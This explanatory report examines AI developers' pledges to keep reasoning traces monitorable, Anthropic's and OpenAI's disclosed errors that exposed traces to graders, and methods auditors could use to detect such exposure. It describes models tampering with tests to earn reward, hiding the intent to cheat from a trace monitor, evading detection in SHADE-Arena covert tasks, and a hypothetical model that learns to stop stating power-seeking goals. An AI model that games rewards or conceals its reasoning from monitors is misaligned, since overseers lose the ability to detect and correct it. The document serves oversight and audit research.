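# Verifying and enforcing AI developers' pledges to keep chain-of-thought reasoning monitorable

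## What developers have promised about reasoning traces, and what would count as a breach

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers a question or takes an action. On a hard programming task, a trace can run to many pages as the model restates the problem, tries an approach, finds an error and starts again. Many products show users only a summary of the raw trace, which is the text as the model wrote it. Developers use software to read raw traces because models that are about to cheat on a task or mislead a user quite often write that they will. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating.

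Some developers have made monitorability pledges, which are public statements that they will preserve the monitorability of their models' reasoning traces or that they avoid practices that damage it. These pledges are hard for outsiders to check because training takes place on the developer's own computers and leaves little evidence that anyone else can see. They are also short and hedged, and they do not clearly cover some acts that would make traces less useful.

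### How a reward can change what a model writes

Language models first learn by predicting large amounts of text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks repeatedly. Each attempt is called an episode. A grader, which is a program or another model, scores the episode, and the score helps set a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in episodes with high rewards and less likely to repeat what it wrote in those with low rewards. This affects the reasoning trace as well as the answer, even when the grader scored only the answer.

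Trace grading means letting the content of a model's reasoning trace influence its reward in training. Suppose that a grader runs a set of software tests and gives one point if they pass. A model can earn the point by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests, and if it tampers, it may or may not first write in its trace that it will. The reward is the same in every case, so it doesn't favour silent cheating over open cheating. Now suppose that a second program reads the trace and deducts half a point whenever it finds talk of cheating. Open cheating then earns half a point, while honest work and silent cheating still earn a full point. Training moves the model away from open cheating, partly towards honest work and partly towards silent cheating. When the model can't solve a problem honestly, it can earn the full point only by cheating silently.

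How much training can reduce a trace's value to monitors depends on why the trace was informative in the first place. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons, necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, which passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the trace. Propensity is the model's tendency to reason in writing even on easier tasks that don't require it. Training can change this tendency without removing the necessity. Even when a task requires written reasoning, the incriminating part may be short enough for the model to leave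 out.

### The experiment behind the rule

The published rule against trace grading goes back to an experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI was training a reasoning model of the same class as its o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. The model received partly finished code and an instruction to make all the tests pass. GPT-4o monitored it for attempts to subvert the tests, and caught far more of them when it could read the model's reasoning traces as well as its actions. During the run, the model found two exploits that worked in nearly all the training environments, and staff had to patch each one by hand.

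OpenAI then tried to suppress the cheating in a separate run by lowering the reward for episodes that triggered the monitor. The penalised model cheated less than the unpenalised one and solved more tasks properly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the traces no longer disclosed the intent.

For these runs, OpenAI let the monitor see only the trace, not the actions, to study the effect in isolation, and it notes that this kind of concealment was possible only because of this restriction. The experiment therefore shows that penalizing traces can teach a model concealment in its traces, but not that a monitor that saw everything the model did would have missed as much.

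OpenAI advised against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models" (CoT means chain of thought). It included the word "strong" from the start because the same publication reported that light pressure could make models both more capable and better behaved. OpenAI still advised "extreme caution" with light pressure, since a developer would find it hard to tell when concealment begins. The idea is probably older than the experiment, though the evidence for this is one commenter's hedged recollection, in a LessWrong discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that many people at OpenAI already wanted to keep optimisation pressure off traces for safety reasons.

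### What the developers have said

The paper by Korbak and 40 co-authors is the broadest statement in the field, but it contains no ban on trace grading. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that report a model's test results at release), and use the scores when they decide what to train and deploy. They list direct supervision of traces among the things that could degrade monitorability, along with heavier reinforcement learning, indirect pressure and new architectures. But if rewarding the reasoning process greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly, they write, a developer might reasonably accept the trade-off. They also warn that "firm commitments to protect CoT behavior in its current form" could get in the way of better safety measures. The signatories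 include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but according to a footnote they signed as individuals.

OpenAI's own pledge is more specific. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, published on the company's alignment blog in April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that "we aim to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought" and that they also aim to evaluate monitorability continually. The next paragraph makes a firmer but conditional commitment. As long as monitorability remains an important layer in its safety strategy, OpenAI "will report results on monitorability evaluations" in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models.

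In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and that Amazon and Meta later joined, recommended a set of norms. The training norm in its *Issue Brief* (2026) is: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" The Forum asks developers, "where appropriate", to avoid training the trace "for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". Taken literally, that allows much trace grading, since a developer who penalises bad thoughts usually wants better actions. The design norm is: "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning", until other methods of looking inside a model give similar insight. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

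Anthropic has mostly described how it trained each model. In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, it wrote that nothing about the model's training "should actively compromise faithfulness", meaning the match between the trace and the computation that produced the answer. It also wrote that it had no trusted measure of faithfulness and did not regard it as "currently load-bearing for safety". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic states more plainly that the model's reinforcement learning, like that of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, used no rewards or penalties that depended on "the content of the model's reasoning text". It adds that earlier stages of training used some examples containing reasoning text from prior models. These claims about finished training runs could be false, but they include no promise about future models.

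I found no company pledge on trace grading from any of the other large developers. Google belongs to the Forum, and eleven Google DeepMind employees, including co-founder Shane Legg, signed the Korbak paper. The paper has one signatory from Meta and none from xAI, which has made no company statement either. I found neither signatories nor statements from DeepSeek, Alibaba or the other leading Chinese developers. The lack of a pledge doesn't show that a company grades traces, but it leaves outsiders with no promise to hold the company to.

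None of these statements offers outsiders access to the raw traces. On the developers' account, making the traces public would put companies under pressure to train models to produce presentable ones, which is what the pledges are meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending disclosure for this reason, and Korbak and colleagues take no position on it.

### Process, architecture and outcome

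The promises concern different things, and the evidence that would show a breach differs accordingly.

A process pledge is about how a developer trains a model. Examples are OpenAI's aim to keep strong pressure off traces and the Forum's norm about traces looking nice. Evidence of a breach would be in the training records: the code that computes the reward, the exact text that each grader received, the examples used for fine-tuning, and the logs that show how many episodes a fault affected. Few people outside a company see these records, though according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside assessors some access to source code, training data and saved versions of models. The traces are poor evidence because a clean one may come from a well-behaved model or from one that training has taught to leave misbehavior out of its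 traces.

A visible change for the worse in the traces would also not prove a breach, because traces can change even if developers never grade them. Grading only outputs still affects traces somewhat, since the same parameters produce both. A model trained towards agreeable answers may start to write agreeable traces, an effect called spillover. Korbak and colleagues describe an even less direct route, in which developers use a monitor to find and patch faulty tasks and so, over several training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor does not detect.

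An architecture pledge is about how a developer builds a model. Latent reasoning, which a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it as text, would breach such a pledge. Proof would come from the design documents, the code that runs the model, or the model's weights. An outsider without these can test how well the model solves problems when it may not write a trace. A sudden improvement would suggest a breach but not prove one, because ordinary progress can produce the same result. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, but so does lower perplexity, meaning that the underlying model has become better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra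 runs its layers repeatedly, which only internal documents could confirm or refute.

An outcome pledge is about how monitorable the model turns out to be, whatever the cause. No developer named here has promised a minimum level, although this kind of pledge seems the easiest to check, because in principle anyone with access to the traces can run a test. OpenAI has promised to measure and report monitorability, so a fall in the published score would not be a breach. The breach an outsider could establish would be the release of a new frontier reasoning model whose system card has no monitorability results.

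A fall in measured monitorability would also need careful interpretation. In a test for deliberate underperformance described by Guan and colleagues, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. When they corrected the statistics, the drop turned out to be noise. The model had largely stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor was being marked down for missing behavior that was not there. Comparing companies is harder still. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that developers publish four indicators, two on the quality of traces and two on how much a monitor gains from them. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

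Reasoning can become harder to monitor even if developers keep every pledge about process. In March 2026 OpenAI called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but cautioned that this might not last. In June Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's reasoning text was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. By November OpenAI had concluded that models "will become harder to monitor through their CoT" as they grow more intelligent. It based this on how well models reason without a trace and how much they can control what they write in one, which it calls imperfect proxies for monitorability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase that control, and neither breaches any of OpenAI's pledges.

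### Three acts that test the wording

The hedges in the pledges are easiest to judge against a particular act, such as a programmer passing the whole transcript of each episode to a grader that should have received only the final answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let rewards depend on traces in some training runs. In this example, the pressure on the trace would be direct, because the reward would depend on it. Whether the pressure would be "strong" is unclear. That might depend on the share of episodes affected, the weight of the grader in the total reward, or whether the grader in fact reacted to anything in the traces, and OpenAI has published no threshold for any of these. "Aim to" is the more generous hedge, because OpenAI could try to keep the pledge and still fail. To show that OpenAI had broken its word, an outsider would need evidence that the company had not really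 tried, for instance that it had no check to keep traces away from graders. The accident would hardly count as a breach of the Forum's norm, since nobody set out to make the traces look nice. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.5 is stricter than OpenAI's pledge or the Forum's norm. It would be false if such a fault had occurred in that model's reinforcement learning and affected its rewards, whatever anyone intended and however small the effect.

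The order reverses if a developer collects traces from an older model, removes the awkward passages by hand or with another program, and trains a new model to imitate the result. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies examples and receives no reward. Anthropic's sentence would remain true, because it covers only rewards and penalties in reinforcement learning, but the Forum's norm describes this practice almost exactly. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. Imitation optimises the trace directly, word by word, but the company's advice came from an experiment with rewards and could be read as covering only those. Much would depend on the edits, since correcting grammar is harmless compared with deleting every passage in which the older model considered cheating. Unedited traces can also do damage. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* points out that if the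 older model had already learned to obscure its thinking, new models first trained on its traces could partly inherit the habit.

A length penalty has a more ordinary motive, which is to save money. A developer takes a little off the reward for each additional token, and the traces become terse. Because the penalty depends only on a trace's length, Anthropic's phrase about "the content" of the reasoning text would permit it, at least on a narrow reading. The penalty is direct pressure in OpenAI's sense, again of unknown strength. Under the Forum's norm, it does not make traces look nice, but saving money is a purpose "other than producing better outputs and actions". The developer would answer that all else was not equal because longer traces cost more, but that answer seems to apply to almost any commercial decision.

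Terse traces could be harmful. Korbak and colleagues count shortening as a form of direct supervision and warn that a length penalty may lead a model to skip important steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) used compression as one of three methods to produce models with less monitorable traces. Adding a stage of training that rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output improved monitorability in all three cases. This result comes from research models, and whether it would hold up in the training of a frontier system is an open question. It still makes a flat ban on trace grading less attractive, because the ban would also forbid this remedy. The words "strong" in OpenAI's pledge and "all else equal" in the Forum's leave room for it. That vagueness is useful here, but it also means that an outsider with all the training records could not say with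 confidence whether the length penalty broke OpenAI's pledge.

### From intention to duty

How much a breach matters also depends on the kind of document that contains the pledge. In a statement of intent, such as OpenAI's "we aim to avoid", a company describes what it is trying to do, and it can revise or drop the statement with some embarrassment. In a published policy, a company specifies what it will do and in which cases, so a breach is easy to recognise. The promise to report monitorability results in system cards comes close to this. The Forum's norms rank below both because they are advice to companies in general, and the Korbak paper binds nobody.

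A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A commitment in a framework carries more weight than one in a blog post because the company ties it to decisions about development and release, and some American laws hold developers to the frameworks they publish. None of the statements quoted above appears in a safety framework. A company cannot rewrite a legal duty as it can a blog post or a framework, and someone outside the company has the authority to enforce that duty and usually some power to demand evidence.

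The difference matters in practice for OpenAI's promise to report. The promise applies only as long as monitorability remains an important layer in the company's safety strategy, and OpenAI decides whether it does. In December 2026, draganover wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. If OpenAI did so, it could stop publishing the results without breaking the promise.

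## Anthropic's training runs that exposed reasoning traces to the reward

Anthropic's training put pressure on its own models' reasoning traces in three known incidents. One, in 2025, involved Claude Opus 4, and staff had no shared understanding of whether they were supposed to avoid such pressure. The other two were technical errors that the company disclosed in 2026. A very small one affected Claude Opus 4.6, and a much larger one affected Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders learned of all three incidents because Anthropic published them, in one case after a question from a reviewer.

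### Claude Opus 4

In October, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued, in part, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But it acknowledged that neither Opus 4 nor its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, had strictly met the usual standard of keeping a model's reasoning trace isolated from the reward during training. Training had applied "some optimization pressure that likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their traces. Anthropic did not publicly identify the tasks or graders involved, but it shared further details with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was reviewing the report.

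According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the model had received no negative reward directly on its trace for reasoning about scheming, deception or similar misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the trace was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only through METR's questions. The pressure went back at least to Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, months before METR's review began on 20 August.

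Anthropic had not promised to avoid this, and wrote that it had no strict policy against such pressure. Partly because of METR's review, it had moved away from the practice in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on reasoning traces in future assessments.

The discovery weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. METR thought a model could learn not to write about misaligned goals, especially if training had pushed it that way, and would then show very little sign of them. As evidence against concealment, Anthropic had reported that talk of reward hacking (earning reward by an unintended shortcut) in the traces fell during training at the same rate as reward hacking in the code. METR was not persuaded, because it is not obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its hacking. METR still agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4 was very low, mainly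 because the model was not capable enough to do much harm.

### Two technical errors

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic amended the system card for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". A reader would reasonably have expected the next model to follow the same practice, although Anthropic had still not promised that it would.

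The system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, disclosed an error that had let the reward depend on reasoning traces. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Because the system card disclosed the error, Anthropic's staff probably found it around the time of release, at most a few months after it occurred.

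They had missed a much larger error, which Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers, disclosed on 7 April 2026. This technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In a run of a million episodes, it would affect 80,000, while the smaller error would affect fewer than 100. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In some cases the traces also reached preference models, which score responses by how much people are expected to like them.

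The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the training of at least three models, and Anthropic did not disclose it until about two months after releasing the first of them. In the paragraph disclosing the error, Anthropic does not explain how staff found it. The company redacted the end of that paragraph, citing intellectual property protection, and planned to show the redacted text to some external reviewers. Anthropic does not list Opus 4.5 among the affected models, so the disclosure does not contradict its statement about that model's rewards.

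Anthropic mentions two other ways in which pressure could have reached Mythos Preview's traces. Filters that could read traces selected some of the fine-tuning examples. Early in its training, the model also learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Pressure from the Opus 4 period could therefore have had some influence on a model trained a year later, even if Anthropic's reward code had worked perfectly.

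### How much it mattered

Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the larger error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought some effect was plausible. One of its tests is SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete both an assigned task and a secret harmful one while a monitor watches. On runs with long traces, Mythos Preview's success rate at staying undetected was about 3.8%, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes. The error is one possible cause, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

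Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, citing Anthropic's system cards, reported that the exposure also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. The two models did not differ significantly in their SHADE-Arena results or their scores on the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues. Opus 4.8 had less control over its traces than other recent Anthropic models, which is good for monitoring. But the two models presumably differed in many other ways, so these results are weak evidence for or against an effect of the exposure.

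One commenter argued that the error could not have had any effect, because a grader for an office task checks whether the spreadsheet is right, and the model's reasoning is irrelevant to that. This is probably correct for a grader that only compares cell values. Another commenter replied that a language model grader might mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if instructed to judge only whether the task was complete. The second view fits better with Anthropic's account, since the company said that showing traces to reward code, including preference models, "would have applied some supervision" to the traces. The amount of supervision depends on what share of the 8% had language model graders, which Anthropic has not published.

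Redwood Research was more concerned about how the errors had happened than about the damage to these models. Anthropic had noticed one such error and still not found the other. In Redwood's view, a company that is unsure whether it is training its models as planned cannot fully trust its own safety assessments, and the problem will grow as developers hand more of the work to AI systems. Redwood speculated that many teams were building training environments (types of task, each with its own tools and grader) in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for keeping traces out of all the graders. It estimated that one person could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

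Redwood also cautioned against reading too much into the incidents. Anthropic's risk case relied little on traces, so protecting them had not been a top priority, and Redwood thought the company took more care over the more central parts of its safety work. Consistent with this, Anthropic wrote in the *Alignment Risk Update* that it had little confidence in any frontier model to give a complete account of its reasoning. It did rely on the narrower claim that the model doesn't conceal step-by-step reasoning that takes place in the trace. As evidence, it reported that paraphrasing Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems did not hurt its performance, so the model was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. This result has little bearing on whether the model leaves out an intention to cheat.

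A writer at Redwood Research guessed that spillover from rewards on answers, more than the accidents, explains why Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Claude models do not sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer, where rewards apply legitimately. If he is right, fixing the reward code would restore only part of the lost monitorability.

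Anthropic does not appear to have answered Redwood publicly. It had already conceded much of the point in the *Alignment Risk Update*, where it wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". The drop in exposure for Opus 4.8 suggests that Anthropic at least partly fixed the problem. Outsiders could do little more than criticise, because they had no broken promise to point to, and even criticism depended on the company's openness, which Redwood praised. Redwood also applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed, though OpenAI turned out to have had accidents too. Redwood had based its praise on how frankly OpenAI's models described their misbehaviour and on what it had heard about the company's efforts.

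### Reading what the grader received

As a simple check, Redwood suggested that an auditor draw 100 episodes at random from a training run and read the exact input that the reward function received for each. If an input contains the model's reasoning, the trace was exposed. The auditor has to know to look for this, and Redwood thought that not knowing might have been part of the problem at Anthropic.

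If an error affects a share *p* of all episodes, a random sample of *n* episodes misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sample of 100 would have missed the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes, with probability 0.92^100, or about 0.02%, so the check would almost certainly have caught it. A sample of the same size would miss an error that affects 0.01% of episodes about 99% of the time.

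| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 episodes rules out, with 95% confidence, only an error that affects more than about 3% of episodes. Reading 30,000 grader inputs by hand is impractical, but a developer can use a program to search every episode's grader input for passages from its reasoning trace, as OpenAI has done with an automated detector. The search can miss a trace that was summarised or reformatted before it reached the grader, so some reading by hand is still useful.

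These figures assume that the auditor samples from the whole run. Errors of this kind occur in the code of particular environments, so exposed episodes are concentrated there. Anthropic's larger error affected only three areas, and an auditor who received 10,000 episodes of ordinary programming would have found no exposed episodes. Even a properly random sample is inefficient, because most of its episodes come from the largest environments and it may include none from a small one.

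Stratified sampling deals with both problems by taking some episodes from every environment. Suppose a run has 1,000 environments and a single faulty one supplies 0.01% of the episodes. Random sampling needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding it. Taking one episode from each environment needs only 1,000 and is certain to find it if the fault exposes every trace in that environment. If the fault exposes only half of them, taking five episodes from each environment, or 5,000 in total, would catch it about 97% of the time. Because developers change their code during a run, the auditor should also sample each environment at several points. The smaller Opus 4.6 error is a reason to take extra episodes from the end of the run, where Redwood thought that even a few affected episodes could have influenced the model's behaviour.

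For this check, the developer has to give the auditor a complete list of environments, an index of the episodes in each, with their dates, and the stored grader inputs and raw traces for the episodes the auditor picks. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights. Some of the material is commercially sensitive, because the tasks a company trains on are among its more valuable secrets. The company also may not have kept every grader input. If it rebuilds the inputs from its current code, the auditor learns what the code does now, which may differ from what it did during training.

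### Changing the trace and scoring again

An exposed trace may have had no effect on the reward, as the commenter argued about office tasks. Redwood Research proposed a second test that measures the effect directly. The auditor takes a finished episode, changes the trace, keeps the answer and every action the same, and reruns the reward function. If the reward changes, the trace influenced it.

Lightly rewording the trace might not change the score even if the grader reads every line, so the auditor should try changes likely to lower or raise it, such as inserting a plan to cheat or deleting one. Halving the trace would reveal a length penalty, provided the test covers the whole reward calculation. An auditor who reads only the graders' inputs could miss that penalty if separate code applies it.

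Language-model graders can also give different scores to the same episode. Suppose a grader's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. A half-point penalty for talk of cheating would be obvious after a few repetitions. To detect a shift of 0.02 points at twice its standard error, the auditor would need to score the original and altered versions about 50 times each. The auditor could instead spread the repetitions over many episodes from the same environment.

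If the reward stays the same, that shows only that these particular changes did not affect it, so the test works best when someone also reads the inputs. Neither check would detect habits that a model had picked up from its predecessors, or the filters that selected Mythos Preview's fine-tuning examples, since those filters involved no reward.

The alteration test demands more of the developer, which has to provide working copies of the reward code and any grader models, with their instructions, as they were at that point in the run. For computer-use tasks, the grader may inspect the state of the machine after the model has finished, so the developer must have saved that state too. The developer could keep all of this on its own premises and let the auditor choose the episodes, specify the changes and receive the scores. A developer can also run the test itself before training starts. A commenter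 on Redwood's post pointed out that software companies routinely include such tests in the automated checks that new code must pass.

### Knowing that the sample is real

Both checks assume that the episodes came from the run that produced the released model. A developer that wanted to hide trace grading could prepare a clean set of logs or leave the faulty environments off the list.

Cryptographic hashes would make it harder for the developer to substitute false logs. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The developer could lodge hashes of its logs with a third party each day during training. The auditor would later choose episodes at random and check that their files matched the hashes. This would stop the developer from rewriting the logs later, but not from writing false ones at the time. To test for that, the auditor could have a short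 stretch of training repeated from a saved version of the model, using the logged episodes and rewards, and check whether the result closely matched the next saved version. If it did, and the last saved version matched the model that customers use, fake logs would have to reproduce the real training almost exactly. However, repeating even a short stretch is expensive, and the auditor would need supervised access to the weights.

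METR's review of Opus 4 relied only on documents, written answers and conversations. METR said it could not directly verify some of the figures it received, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into its models. As its one check on the company's honesty, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers.

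## OpenAI's accidental grading of traces and the outside review of its findings

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic disclosed its larger error, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given some graders the reasoning traces of the models they scored. In "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL", OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little damage. Redwood Research saw a draft of the post before publication and assessed that argument in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

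About two weeks before the disclosure, in the April post that contained its pledge, OpenAI announced that it had added monitorability results to the system cards of several existing models. One of these, GPT-5.4 Thinking, turned out to be among the affected models, but readers could not have learned from those results that graders had seen its traces.

### What the detector found

The graders were language models. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI built a system to detect trace grading automatically, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders had access to traces. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news summary on the community site Skool, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 as affected, and GPT-5.5 as unaffected. If the list is right, the fault went unnoticed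 through several releases.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, compared with the 8% in which Anthropic's larger error exposed traces. The OpenAI figure may overstate the exposure, because OpenAI referred to a "portion of training which had CoT grading" and Redwood could not tell whether the 1.5% was a share of that portion or of all the reinforcement learning. Redwood assumed the latter, the more worrying reading.

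An automated scan can cover far more episodes than a person could read, and OpenAI could run one on finished models only because it had kept enough records. But the list of affected models could be incomplete if records were missing or the detector failed to recognise a trace. Redwood's review does not include a test of the detector. GPT-5.5, though classed as "not affected", could still have inherited habits from an affected predecessor, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones.

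OpenAI fixed the faulty reward code, according to the Skool summary. In a post on X reproduced by traeai, an AI news aggregator, the company said it was also improving its real-time detection, safeguards against accidental grading, monitorability stress tests and internal guidance. Real-time detection would be the most useful of these for keeping a pledge, since a scan after release comes too late to protect the model.

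The accident probably did not break OpenAI's pledge, which covers only strong pressure, because the company's evidence suggests that the accident applied only weak pressure. A critic could argue that a company serious about its aim would have built the detector several models earlier. But Redwood Research had heard before the disclosure that some OpenAI staff had been working hard to keep traces out of training. In any case, the pledge set no consequence for failure.

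### OpenAI's evidence that the damage was small

If reading the trace never changed a grader's score, the exposure could not have taught the model anything. OpenAI therefore compared scores from graders that could read the trace with scores from graders that could not. Graders may also disagree for trivial reasons, so OpenAI compared pairs of graders that both lacked access but had slightly different instructions. The rate of agreement was about the same in both comparisons.

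OpenAI also found that its monitorability score, which summarises a model's results on a set of tests, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected. This is better evidence than a flat score from a single run, because trace grading might lower the score while the rest of the training raises it. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

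The company also reported several experiments on how much trace grading it takes to change what models write. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties the company measured, such as how confident the traces sounded. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading pressure than the accident had for any released model, so the accidental grading probably did not change these properties in the released models either.

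Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and had no major objections to how the company constructs its monitorability score. It judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern about deploying the affected models that the news of trace grading would otherwise have caused. The 80% is a share of that additional concern, not the probability that the models are safe.

The figure is this high because the evidence rules out the worst plausible case, in which graders reacted strongly to what they read and the traces visibly deteriorated. Redwood's remaining concern was effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

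### A penalty too rare to measure

Redwood described a scenario that is consistent with everything OpenAI published. In this hypothetical, the model writes in its trace that it has misaligned goals and wants power in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the affected grader. The grader lowers the reward in those episodes and ignores the trace in all the others. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning such goals, and its traces otherwise stay the same.

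Rewards based only on outputs would not help restore the habit. The monitorability score would not change either, because the model would still write about the behaviour that the tests measure.

The comparison between graders would probably not reveal this. Redwood guessed that two graders without access to traces, given slightly different instructions, might disagree in 3% of episodes, or 30 out of 1,000. In the scenario, the trace changes the score in one episode out of 1,000, which would be hard to detect among those 30 disagreements. Even an effect ten times as common would be hard to distinguish from the effect of different wording. Redwood would have liked OpenAI to publish the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. That would show how much of the variation in reward came from the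 trace. But because it is an average, a severe penalty in a few episodes would barely change it.

Redwood also considered a grader that mostly ignores the trace but 1% of the time shifts its score by one point on a ten-point scale. Redwood was less worried about this case because it expected that such an effect would probably show up in the monitorability score if it were going to cause dangerous damage.

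OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the rare-mention scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood thought they might well be right. Staff, or the models that OpenAI uses to search transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough episodes to notice if one in every thousand contained an open statement of alarming goals. They would be less likely to notice if milder remarks, such as hints of a desire for power, disappeared.

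Even if the model had stopped talking about its goals, monitors might still catch harmful actions about as well as before. Complicated actions take some planning, so the model would probably still reveal what it was doing when it tried to do damage. Researchers trying to find out whether the model had bad goals would lose more. Redwood's tentative estimate was a 3% chance that the training had suppressed statements about goals. If it had, OpenAI would have lost evidence of misalignment, the model might misbehave in subtle ways, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem. Redwood thought OpenAI's evidence did little to reduce this concern, which OpenAI's post did not emphasise.

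OpenAI could investigate this scenario with the alteration test that Redwood had proposed after Anthropic's errors. It would insert statements about wanting power into stored traces and check whether the affected grader gave lower scores. If the scores fell, OpenAI would know how large the penalty was. If they did not, the scenario would lose its main support, however often the model had made such statements in training. Redwood's review does not mention this test, but asks for further training experiments that target rare mentions of misaligned goals, to show how quickly a model learns to drop them.

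### Why the scale of training matters

Whether a rare penalty can change a model depends partly on how many times the model receives it. For the rare-mention scenario, Redwood multiplied the 1.5% of episodes that the affected grader scored by the 0.1% of those in which the trace changed the score, and printed 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The correct product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 episodes in a million instead of 150. The printed figure would be right if the trace changed the score in 1% of the affected grader's episodes, a case Redwood considers in a footnote. The last column of the table uses Redwood's illustrative guess that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens.

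| Case | Share of all episodes | Episodes per million | Tokens, if the run had ten trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader could read the trace | 1.5% | 15,000 | 150 billion |
| The trace changed the score in 1% of those | 0.015% | 150 | 1.5 billion |
| The trace changed the score in 0.1% of those | 0.0015% | 15 | 150 million |

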